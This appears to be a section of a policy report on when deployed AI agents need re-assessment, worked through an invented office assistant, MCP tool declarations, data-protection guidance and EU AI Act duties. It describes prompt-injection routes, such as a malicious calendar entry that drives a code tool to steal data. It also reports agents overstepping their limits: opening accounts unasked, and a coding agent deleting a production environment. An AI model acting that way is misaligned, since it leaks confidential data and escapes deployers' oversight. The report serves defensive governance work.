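| Whether a person approves its actions | No field | No field |

The destructive hint does not show whether an action can be reversed. Sending an email destroys nothing, but it cannot be undone once the recipient has read the message. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the Spanish data protection authority wants companies to pay particular attention to irreversible actions, including sending communications.

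Even accurate hints can mislead an assessor. The "staff_lookup" tool in change B may give the assistant access to sickness records. But the tool modifies nothing and interacts with nothing outside the company, so its server would correctly mark it as read-only and not open-world. These are the most reassuring values available, and the maintainers suggest that a harness might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool.

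A vendor blog, MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), describes a proposal for three hints that would fill some of the gaps: whether a tool reads private data, whether it can send data out, and whether its effects can be undone. In March, five formal proposals for further annotations were also open, including one on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of open questions, a working group is discussing whether hints should be able to change between calls. Such changes could make hints more accurate, but a stored list would no longer capture everything the server had declared.

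### A re-assessment fed by declarations

Despite these gaps, a harness could use tool lists to decide which changes need a person's attention. It would work like this:

1. **Store:** At the assessment, the harness saves the full tool list from every server, with the server's address and version and the account it used.
2. **Fetch:** At the start of each session, and whenever a change notice arrives, it asks for the current list with the same account.
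3. **Compare:** It computes a hash of each tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If the hashes match, the declaration is the same.
4. **Classify:** It sorts each difference by whether the tool brings in outside text, reads confidential data, changes something or sends data out.
5. **Decide:** It admits the change, restricts the tool or refers it to a person.

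Harnesses often skip the second step. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, observed that harnesses typically do not fetch and verify a tool's definition again after a user approves the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, found in March that harnesses still did not alert users when a definition changed.

The office assistant's harness might handle differences as follows.

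| Difference | What it means | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New page-numbering tool (change A) | No outside text, confidential data or way out | Admit |
| New "staff_lookup" tool (change B) | A fifth source of confidential data | Keep it switched off and refer it to a person |
| New file-conversion tool (change D) | A way out that nobody watches | Require approval for every file and refer it to a person |
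| A read-only tool loses its hint | It may now change things | Require approval for every call |
| A reworded description | Unclear | Keep the old wording and refer it to a person |

If the provider has defined a change envelope, the program can use it to decide which differences to admit. But it can't classify the differences from the declared fields alone, because those fields don't show which tools handle confidential data or can send data out without human oversight. Someone has to label each tool with this information when connecting it, or a program has to infer it from the tool's description.

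Changes C and E do not alter the list, because the code sandbox was already on it and a request for a ranking changes only how the assistant is used. Change D alters the list only if the harness registers the conversion service as a tool. If the assistant uploads files through an ordinary web page, the list stays the same.

### The Spanish authority's "rule of 2"

To classify a new tool, the company also has to consider the tools the agent already has. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a simple test for this in guidance published on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The test began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and Meta and others later adapted it for agents.

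As AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) explains, an agent should never do all of the following at once:

1. process information from sources that nobody controls;
2. access sensitive information;
3. act automatically.

The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email. It reads messages from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems and sends replies by itself. The authority would not allow this configuration, because an attacker could send a message that tells the agent to reply with the sensitive information. An agent may combine any two of the three, with a safeguard in place of the third:

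| The agent does | The company must |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Prevent any automatic action without human supervision |
| 2 and 3 | Guarantee the integrity and security of the information the agent uses |
| 1 and 3 | Keep sensitive information and personal data away from the agent |

At release, the office assistant did the first two: it read web pages and confidential files, and a person approved every email. Change B doesn't affect its compliance, because it could already read sensitive information. Change D breaks the rule, because the assistant can now send files to an outside service without a person's approval. If the company requires a person to approve each file, the assistant complies again.

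That analysis counts only actions that send data out of the company, but the AEPD also counts internal actions, such as changing the agent's long-term memory or copying sensitive information elsewhere in the organisation. On this wider reading, change C is also a problem, because the assistant saves a script without supervision. An assistant that writes to its own memory unsupervised may have broken the rule on the day of release. The wider reading is reasonable because a planted instruction saved in memory can take effect weeks later, but it would rule out many ordinary agents.

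The AEPD calls the rule a minimum and a starting point focused on cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires data to be accurate and limited to what the task needs. An assistant that reads someone's sickness record to draft a birthday card could break that law even if no attacker is involved.

### Counting the routes out

The rule of 2 gives only a yes or a no. A company can get more detail by counting the routes an attack could take from outside text, through confidential data, to an outward action that nobody approves. If *u* tools bring in outside text, *s* tools read confidential data and *a* tools can send data out unattended, the number of routes is

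R = u × s × a.

The office assistant was released with three tools of the first kind, four of the second and none of the third.

| State of the assistant | u | s | a | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After change B only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After change D only | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| After both | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

Change B adds no routes if the assistant has no unattended way out, but it adds three if change D came first. An assessment of the personnel database on its own would miss this difference. The protocol's maintainers also describe risk as a property of the whole session, not of any single server. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The calendar server brought in the attacker's instructions, and the code tool made the theft possible.

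The most useful information is whether the count is zero. A rise from 0 to 12 means an attack has become possible. A rise from 12 to 15 does not mean the risk has risen by a quarter, because the formula weights all sources equally, and the personnel database might be worth more to a thief than the other four combined. The count also depends on the labels. The conversion service returns files that could contain planted instructions, so it could also be labelled a source of outside text. Change D alone would then give 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 routes.

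The count of zero at release is correct only if the code sandbox had no internet connection. If the sandbox could reach the internet to fetch the package in change C, it was an unattended way out from the start, and the true count was 12. The tool list would not have shown this, because it has no field for a tool's network access.

### How well declarations match behaviour

One large comparison of tool descriptions with code comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% of the descriptions did not match the code. Their definition covers two kinds of mismatch. If Φ is what a tool does and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, a description is inconsistent when

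Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) is not contained in Ψ(claimed).

A tool that claims to search local and cloud files but only searches local ones fails the first test, and a search tool that also uploads every query to a remote server without declaring it fails the second. A description that lists an effect that never happens can still pass the second test, which is sensible because the danger comes from undeclared effects.

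The 9.93% counts mismatches, not dangerous tools. Most of the mismatches concerned what a tool does, and exaggeration was especially common. An assistant that picks a tool with an exaggerated description will probably fail at its task, but that is less serious than leaking a contract. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches, so a company that chooses its servers carefully may see far fewer. Shi and colleagues used a language model to judge each pair, so some verdicts will be wrong. Their method needs source code, which an outside service may not publish.

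Tool descriptions are better evidence of where a tool gets its data than of how risky it is. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a program that reads only the declarations and predicts how an attacker could plant instructions. Human reviewers who checked the source code found that the program correctly identified the external data sources for 93.7% of tools. Their agreement with its risk ratings after seeing the code was lower, averaging 69.8% on a set of 97 tools. A program could therefore probably estimate *u* from the descriptions, but a person should check a rating that decides whether to admit a tool.

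The hints are less informative, because the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone thought about it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints for 98,291 tools on the remote servers it could reach from a 27 July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry. For 52.8% of the tools, the server marked the tool as read-only but also filled in the destructive hint, which has no meaning for a tool that changes nothing. The figure was 26.0% without one dominant publisher. Among servers that gave any hints, the typical server used the same combination for 79.4% of its tools. Its tools may really be alike, or someone may have copied the values from one tool to the next.

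### How often declarations change after approval

Comparisons made at one moment, like those above, cannot show how long a description stays accurate. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which used data collected from five public platforms in March 2025, lists this as a limitation and calls for a study over time.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official registry over 89 days, from April to July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

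Suppose an agent uses ten servers that change independently, each with the average probability. The chance that at least one entry changes within 30 days is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. The chance that at least one description changes is about 29%. A company that had a person review every changed entry would have something to review in most months, but not every day. For many agents the true figures will be lower, because a few very active servers raise the average.

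Bharti found that, despite this concentration, re-checking the 5% of servers that change most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because most of those servers had never changed before. He recommends re-checking a server whenever the hash of its description changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole registry. Each description in his data is a summary of up to 100 characters for the whole server. He did not observe the tool lists that agents receive, which may change more or less often.

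*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers and found that the registry keeps a history of each server's description, software packages and addresses, but not of its tool definitions. A company that wants to know how a tool has changed must therefore keep its own copies of the tool's definitions.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its declaration stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their first-day answers, although no server's reported version changed. The sample is small, and a different answer is not necessarily harmful, since a weather service should give a new forecast each day. Still, the results show that an unchanged version number is poor evidence that a tool behaves as it did before.

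### Limits and remedies

Declarations can fail as evidence in several ways. The supplier may describe the tool falsely or carelessly. It may also change the service but keep the name, as in ETDI's invented example of a wallpaper program, "Daily Wallpaper v1.0", that later starts to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds. Or the description may be accurate but too general to be useful, as when a command-line tool is described as one that "runs a command".

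| Remedy | False declaration | Changed service, same name | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Identifies who made it | No help if the declaration stays the same | No help |
| Version pinning | No help | Works for code the company runs itself | No help |
| Independent testing | Works if a test triggers the hidden behaviour | Works if someone repeats the tests | Covers only a few of the possible commands |
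| Observed calls | Can reveal it once the tool is in use | Can reveal it once the tool is in use | Shows each command |

Signing protects a declaration against tampering. In A2A, the publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that spacing and order do not matter, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has altered the card. The Agentic AI Foundation still advises developers to treat a card as untrusted input. A signature proves who made a claim and that it has not changed since, but not that the claim is true. ETDI proposes signed and versioned definitions for MCP tools, but the July release notes do not mention them.

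**Version pinning** means accepting only the version that someone assessed. It works well for a package that the company runs on its own computers, because the harness can check the hash of the code itself, but a pinned package gets no security fixes until someone assesses the new version. For a remote service, the company can pin only a label that the supplier controls, and all seven tools in ProbeID changed while their labels stayed the same.

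**Independent testing** examines behaviour directly. In ProbeID, a gate compared each tool's answers with a reference recorded when the tool was admitted. In a simulated attack in which a trusted server turned malicious, the gate cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% over 16 tasks. Tests like this can raise false alarms. In the 77-day study, ten tools appeared to have changed by the end, but three of these cases came from the measuring equipment.

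Other testers have had worse results. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of a sample of security scanners' alerts. It also cites an audit of 414 servers on the public internet, in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between test runs. Some tools are also risky to test, because checking that a payment tool really pays requires making a payment.

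**Comparing declarations with observed calls** works even when a tool's description contains almost no information. The harness records what the agent requested and what happened, then checks for effects the declaration does not cover. For example, the page-numbering tool should not contact an outside address. The log would also contain the commands behind change C, which the tool list omits.

This method detects a leak only after the first file has left. The protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing where a company needs a guarantee, and they warn that a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. The company could set the office assistant's harness to block every unapproved outside address and use the log to see which ones the assistant tried to reach.

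The company's logs also don't record what happens inside the supplier's systems, so none of these remedies is likely to reveal that the file-conversion service has begun to keep copies of contracts. The company would need an agreement with the supplier that forbids this and gives it the right to inspect the service, or it could convert its confidential files on its own computers.

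## Triggers proposed for re-assessing an agent in use

A re-assessment trigger is a stated event, threshold or date at which someone must judge a system's risk again. A new tool can be one trigger, and a program that compares tool lists can spot it almost instantly. But the program will miss an account the agent opened on a web page, or a new way staff use the agent, so a company needs other triggers as well to know when an agent's assessment has lapsed.

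When a trigger is met, the company can restrict the agent (for instance, by requiring a person's approval before it uses a particular tool), suspend it, re-test only the part that changed, or carry out a full re-assessment. It should choose the response in advance, because the person who receives an alarm may not have the authority to switch off a system that other departments rely on.

### Six kinds of trigger

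- **A date:** the review takes place after a fixed interval, whatever has happened.
- **A recorded change:** the review starts when a log, a tool list or an update notice shows that part of the system has changed.
- **A capability threshold:** the review starts when tests show that the system has reached a level of ability that someone defined beforehand.
- **Measured drift:** the review starts when the agent's behaviour departs from the assessed baseline by more than a set amount.
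- **Accumulated small changes:** the review starts when changes that were each too small to matter add up to a large one.
- **An incident:** the review starts when the agent causes harm or comes close to it.

| Trigger | Who must notice | Evidence needed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The provider or deployer, from a calendar | None to start the review; a record of the current system to complete it | Re-test, with a full re-assessment if the system no longer matches its baseline |
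| Recorded change | Whoever runs the harness | The tools, accounts, permissions and memory before and after | Restrict the new part until someone has tested it |
| Capability threshold | Whoever runs the capability tests, usually the model's developer | Scores from a harness like the one in use | Full re-assessment, with restrictions in the meantime |
| Measured drift | Whoever holds the logs | Enough repeated tests to rule out chance | Re-test, and restrict the agent if the result holds |
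| Accumulated small changes | Whoever keeps the assessed baseline, usually the provider | The assessed version and a history of changes since then | Full re-assessment if the total effect is large |
| Incident | The deployer or the person harmed | A log of what the agent did | Suspend, investigate and re-test before restarting |

A scheduled date is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed anything, but the review can come months after the change. An incident provides the firmest evidence that something is wrong, but by then the harm may already have happened. Someone also has to connect the harm to the agent, which can be difficult because, for example, a competitor that obtains a leaked contract is unlikely to reveal its source.

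The second column is a weak point for commercial agents because the model's developer, the agent's provider and the deployer may each assume that another is watching. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses a similar problem within a single company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the Code's signatories must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These commitments are in the Code's safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, so they do not bind the maker of an ordinary office assistant, but the maker and its customers could divide the same responsibilities by contract.

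### Which changes each trigger would catch

For the office assistant's five changes, the triggers would work roughly as follows.

| Trigger | A: page-numbering tool | B: personnel database | C: package and script | D: file-conversion account | E: ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late | Late | Late, if the reviewer inspects the sandbox | Late, if the reviewer looks for accounts | Late, if the reviewer asks the staff |
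| Recorded change | Yes | Yes | If the harness logs new code | If the harness logs new accounts | No |
| Capability threshold | No | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Measured drift | No | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Accumulated small changes | Adds almost nothing | Yes, especially together with D | If someone recorded it | If someone recorded it | No |
| Incident | No | After harm | After harm | After a leak that someone discovers | After a complaint |

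The recorded-change trigger reliably catches change A, the one change that hardly matters. It catches change D only if the harness records new accounts. The large laboratories rely mainly on the capability threshold for their release decisions, but it would probably catch none of the five changes.

Change E is hard to spot because no part of the software has to change. A drift monitor might detect that the assistant has started reading 60 CVs in a row and producing ordered lists of names, but only if its designer chose to measure the kind of task as well as the quality of the answers. A reviewer could find this out in a few minutes by asking the HR department what it uses the assistant for. This is a good reason to include interviews in a dated review instead of relying only on logs.

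### Reviews that the law already requires

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Article 35(11) requires the organisation to review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches that assessment, at least when the risk changes. The duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how to process the data and is usually the deployer. It applies whether or not the AI system is high-risk under the AI Act.

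Article 35(11) could therefore cover several changes to an ordinary office assistant that the AI Act's rules on substantial modification do not cover. Change B gives the assistant access to sickness records, change D sends personal data to a new recipient, and change E uses personal data to judge applicants. Each could change the risk enough to require a review. If the company had never needed an impact assessment before, it would have none to review, but a change like E could require it to carry out its first one.

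This trigger is weak because a program cannot detect a change in risk from a log. Someone must already have noticed the new database or account and thought about its consequences. Article 35(11) also sets no fixed interval for re-assessment, so it does not require a scheduled review that might find an account the deployer had missed. It does not cover confidential information unrelated to people, such as the prices in a supply contract.

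Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it may affect and how it may harm them. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

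Article 27(2) requires a deployer to update the information if it considers any of these elements to have changed or gone out of date. This trigger is unusually broad. If the office assistant were high-risk, changes D and E would both call for an update, even though neither involves a new model. Change D would alter the human oversight, and change E could alter the process and the groups affected.

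However, the duty depends on what the deployer "considers" to have changed, and it requires the deployer only to update the information, not to retest the agent or pause its use. Many employers also fall outside it. An ordinary retailer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system would not need the assessment, though a city council would. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a template for these assessments among the European Commission's planned documents. The template could make the trigger more useful by including a field for deployers to give a dated list of the agent's tools and accounts, which is easier to check than a general description of the process.

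Incidents are also a legal trigger for re-assessment. Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents and investigate them without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. "Serious" covers events such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A leak of applicants' medical details might qualify, but a leaked price list probably would not.

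### A four-part minimum for high-risk agents

Nannini and colleagues combine several of these triggers in what they consider the minimum for the provider of a high-risk agent:

1. versioned snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and policy bindings (the rules that apply to its actions), taken at set intervals;
2. continuous monitoring of its behaviour against the baseline from the conformity assessment;
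3. automatic detection of drift beyond set thresholds, which triggers a re-assessment;
4. a documented procedure for deciding whether a detected change is a substantial modification.

Suppose the maker of a high-risk office assistant takes a snapshot every night. The first snapshot after change C will contain the new script if it includes the assistant's stored files. Monitoring then shows whether the assistant makes more mistakes with old file formats than it did at release. If the error rate crosses the threshold, the written procedure determines who decides what to do. The maker can then run the previous night's version on the same files to see whether the script caused the errors.

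The list of things to save seems too short for agents that open accounts. Nannini and colleagues name tools, memory and policy bindings, but a snapshot limited to these might show change D only as a password in the assistant's memory. The provider should also save the accounts and their permissions. A nightly snapshot would also miss a package that the assistant installed in the morning and deleted at noon, so the provider would need a continuous log to record it.

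Nannini and colleagues leave the intervals and thresholds to the provider. A lenient provider could document all four parts and still set a threshold that its agent would almost never cross. An authority would therefore need to check why the provider chose its intervals and thresholds, as well as whether the procedure exists.

They also take the stronger position that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. They argue that a provider cannot show that its agent still meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring if it cannot tell whether the agent has left the assessed range. "Currently" goes too far, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The argument is fairly strong as an interpretation of what the Act will eventually require.

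This argument may rule out too much, though. Nannini and colleagues themselves write that no validated methods for evaluating the behaviour of multi-agent systems have yet been published. If providers need such methods to show compliance, very few high-risk multi-agent systems could lawfully go on sale. An authority might instead accept a narrower agent, with a fixed set of tools and a memory that the provider clears after each task, because there would be much less behaviour to trace.

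### Rath's Agent Stability Index

A drift threshold could use the Agent Stability Index (ASI), which Rath (2026) proposes in *Agent Drift*. The ASI combines 12 measures of how far a multi-agent system has moved from its early behaviour. The measures form four groups, each with its own weight.

| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, *R* | 0.30 | Whether the agents give similar answers to equivalent inputs, reason in similar steps and are as accurate as their stated confidence implies |
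| Tool use, *T* | 0.25 | Which tools they call, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination, *I* | 0.25 | How often they agree, how many messages a handover takes and whether each keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries, *B* | 0.20 | How much the length of answers varies, whether new kinds of error appear and how often people intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The score for a group is the average of its three measures, and the index is

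ASI = 0.30*R* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*.

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The monitor calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. For example, scores of 0.80 for *R*, 0.60 for *T*, 0.80 for *I* and 0.70 for *B* give an index of 0.73, which is below the threshold.

Waiting for three windows makes sense because a language model's outputs vary even when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that in some cases, every output in its single-turn tests was different at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness. A threshold that treated every different answer as drift would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

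The index can miss major changes in an agent's tools and accounts. Suppose a system's use of tools changes so much that *T* falls to zero, while the other three groups remain perfectly stable. The index is then 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so it raises no alarm. Change D would have a much smaller effect, because one new service among hundreds of ordinary tool calls would barely alter the pattern of use. A company could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each group, but one dangerous call might still be too rare to register.

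Stability is also different from safety. An agent that improves at its job will move away from its early behaviour, and one that has been careless since the first day can have a perfect score. None of the 12 measures directly tracks how often an agent refuses harmful requests, a rate that fell sharply in Shao and colleagues' experiment once a coding agent had saved its own strategies. A quarter of the index measures coordination between agents, so a provider would also have to adjust the index for a single agent like the office assistant.

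The evidence for the index is weak because it comes from a simulation rather than from observations of agents at work. Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude models. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the assumptions built into the simulation, which also supplied the correct answers.

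Rath's paper is unclear about whether it studied deployed systems. The limitations section describes data from enterprise applications in financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes only simulated workflows. Some of these had just five interactions, too few to form the 20-interaction baseline. Nannini and colleagues call the study empirical and cite it for the claim that drift follows a non-linear path. That claim is better treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it on real agents.

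A convincing test would run the index on deployed agents and make known changes to them, such as adding a tool or planting a bad memory. The tester could then count how many changes the index detected and how often it gave a false alarm. Until such results exist, a provider should treat 0.75 as a starting guess.

### When small changes add up

A threshold for single changes can allow a large change to happen in small steps. As a backstop, CERRE suggests a periodic review to check whether updates that are not substantial alone together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE does not specify how often the review should happen, and it warns that the benefit has to justify the extra compliance work.

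An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose an agent causes 10 incidents in every 1,000 tasks at release, and the provider re-assesses it after any change that raises this rate by 5% or more. The agent then goes through 20 changes, each of which raises the rate by 2%. None of them reaches the threshold, but together they multiply the rate by

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49.

The agent now causes almost 15 incidents per 1,000 tasks, a rise of 49%. If the provider had compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the third change would have triggered a re-assessment, because three 2% rises compound to about 6%.

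Accumulated changes are also much easier to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 10.2 incidents per 1,000 tasks at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need to observe almost 4 million tasks with each version. Detecting the rise from 10 to 14.9 would take about 8,200 tasks with each version. A provider may therefore be able to show that a year's updates together made the agent worse, even if it cannot tell whether any single update did.

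The baseline should change only after a full re-assessment. Suppose the provider instead holds a review after every second change, finds that the rate has risen by only 4%, and takes the changed agent as its new baseline. No review will find a rise large enough to reach the threshold, but after ten reviews the rate will have risen by the same 49%.

In practice, some changes will raise the incident rate and others will lower it. If ten changes each raise the rate by 2% and ten each lower it by 2%, the rate ends up almost where it started. The number of changes is therefore only a rough guide to their combined effect, though it can still be a useful trigger for measuring that effect. Changes may also interact, so that their combined effect differs from the product of their separate effects. Two harmless tools can create a leak when an agent uses them together, as changes B and D do, so the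 review should look for such combinations as well as for a rising average.

### Graded reviews in Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA revised it on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the new version includes advice on managing changes. It suggests that organisations define four groups of triggers for a review:

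- technical triggers, such as model updates and modified tools;
- environmental triggers, such as a move into a new domain or a change in the business context;
- performance triggers, such as anomalous behaviour or worse results;
- regulatory triggers, meaning changes in compliance requirements.

The environmental group is a useful addition because it can cover change E. Someone still has to report the new task, but with a written rule the HR department would at least know that it should.

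IMDA then grades the reviews by risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may go through a lighter process. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate re-assessment of risk. This lets a company match the review to the change, and it can use the same grades for agents that no law classes as high-risk.

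Treating a prompt refinement as a minor change is risky, however. Shao and colleagues' agents refused far more malicious software projects when an instruction told them to check each one first. Deleting that instruction to save space could easily pass as a prompt refinement, yet it would remove most of the protection. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can cascade into larger effects. Sorting changes by what they let the agent do and which safeguards they affect would be safer.

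The framework also links alerts to responses. A monitor might raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too many times in a given period. Lower-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while higher-priority ones might halt the agent until a person has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA recommends that organisations consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. Organisations have to set the thresholds themselves.

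One of its case studies is Dayos, an automation company that lets an agent close low-risk IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions biweekly. The agent can diagnose harder problems but needs an engineer's approval to fix them, and it may not touch production deployments or security settings. Dayos plans to reconsider some of these bans as safeguards improve, so a re-assessment can loosen an agent's limits as well as tighten them.

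GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, carried out its review before giving agents new access. It first gave coding agents to its own employees, without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. While employees used the agents, GovTech built central logging and a list of permitted servers, and tested these safeguards against attacks. It began to widen access only after this work. With a planned sequence like this, the organisation does not have to detect changes, because it decides when each one happens. The approach works less well when agents can open accounts by themselves. Both case studies describe the organisations' own practice and give no incident rates, so they illustrate the method but do not show how well it works.

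### The workload of screening changes

A company with many agents can't examine every change thoroughly, so it may use an automatic screen to select the ones that need a person. Suppose its agents go through 200 changes a month, of which 2 matter. The screen catches 90% of the changes that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented too. In an average month, the screen produces

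0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 198 = 1.8 + 9.9 = 11.7 flags.

Reviewers receive about 12 flags, of which about 2 are real. The rest are false alarms, even though the screen is right about 95% of the time, because harmless changes are much more common than harmful ones.

If each review takes one working day, reviewing all 200 changes would require about ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 12 flags would take one person a little over half their time. An annual review needs far fewer people but leaves changes unexamined for much longer.

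| Approach | Detailed reviews of changes per year | Important changes caught, out of 24 | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-assess every change | 2,400 | 24, if reviewers make no mistakes | Days, with enough staff |
| Screen, then review the flags | About 140 | About 22 | About a week |
| Annual review only | None; one review of the whole system | Up to 24 | Six months on average |

The delay matters because the agent keeps working in the meantime. With only an annual review, the 24 important changes would each go unreviewed for an average of six months, or 144 months in total. If a screen leads to a review within a week, and an annual review covers the two or so changes that the screen misses, the total falls to about 20 months. The company could reduce this further by switching off each flagged change until someone has reviewed it, but this would also delay about ten harmless changes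 a month.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 20% of harmless changes instead of 5%, it would produce about 41 flags a month and still catch only about 2 important changes. A reviewer who finds one real problem in every 23 flags may start to approve them without reading. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags, but the screen would also miss more important changes.

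The 90% also applies only to changes that reach the screen. If the assistant opens its file-conversion account through an ordinary web page and the harness does not log it, the account is not among the 200 changes, and even a better screen would not catch it. The company could find the account in the annual review by searching the assistant's memory, sandbox and network records for unapproved services.

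## Whether rules built on assessment before release can govern such agents

A careful company can save snapshots, monitor drift and hold annual reviews on its own initiative. Whether the law needs to require these measures is less clear, because the case for requiring them depends on the argument that a release assessment can lapse without anyone noticing. Each of that argument's four premises faces a serious objection.

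### Objections to the four premises

Product testing gives a reason to doubt the first premise, that a release assessment holds only for the system assessed. When a laboratory crash-tests one car, the result covers every car of that type, even with drivers and luggage the laboratory never saw. Likewise, an agent with a new tool may still be within the range of conditions that its assessment covered.

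That correction is fair, but the range is hard to test for an agent. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with *k* tools can combine them over *n* steps in up to *k*ⁿ ways. The office assistant's 12 tools allow 12⁵ = 248,832 five-step sequences, and a thirteenth tool raises this to 371,293. Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, and a sandbox with no network access makes many of them safe at once. Without such limits, a provider can test only a tiny share of the sequences.

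An earlier result can also be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in a new setting, even if nobody adds a tool. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

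Neither the provider nor the deployer can judge an agent's risk alone, because the provider's design affects how easily outside text can redirect the agent, and the deployer decides what the agent can reach. A provider could dispute the second premise, that tools and accounts are part of what makes an agent risky, by replying that access is the deployer's business. This reply fits change B quite well, since the deployer chose to connect the personnel database. But an agent might follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, and ordinary access controls would let it through because it would be using a valid login.

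Permissions also determine how much damage an agent can do by mistake. Gardhouse and Oueslati report in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, which led to a 13-hour outage. An agent without permission to delete the environment could not have done this.

The third premise, that agents gain tools and accounts after release, is true of many agents but not all. A provider can fix the list of tools, block internet access and clear the memory after each task, and the law could require this of high-risk agents. The agents that opened accounts without being asked in the summer of 2026 did so in security tests with their safeguards off. A fixed configuration would prevent changes B and D, but customers would lose much of what they are paying for. A rule requiring this configuration would also have to cover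 the code sandbox, because an agent that can run code and reach the internet can make its own tools.

The strongest objection is to the fourth premise, that nothing reliably reopens the assessment. EU product law has never relied on release assessments alone. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, monitor their systems in use, report serious incidents and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies. If a carmaker ignores reports of failing brakes, people blame the carmaker or the regulator, not the practice of testing cars before sale. On this view, a lapsed assessment is a failure of enforcement, and assessment before release is still a sound concept. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet, so it is too early to say that they have failed.

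The two kinds of failure differ in whether an authority with unlimited staff could name a duty that someone had breached. It could if the deployer of a high-risk office assistant ignored the file-conversion account in change D, so more inspectors would help. If the assistant is not high-risk, the same account breaches none of the Act's high-risk duties, and more inspectors would not help. The complaint about an ordinary assistant is that it never had a conformity assessment, which is a dispute about how many systems the law should cover.

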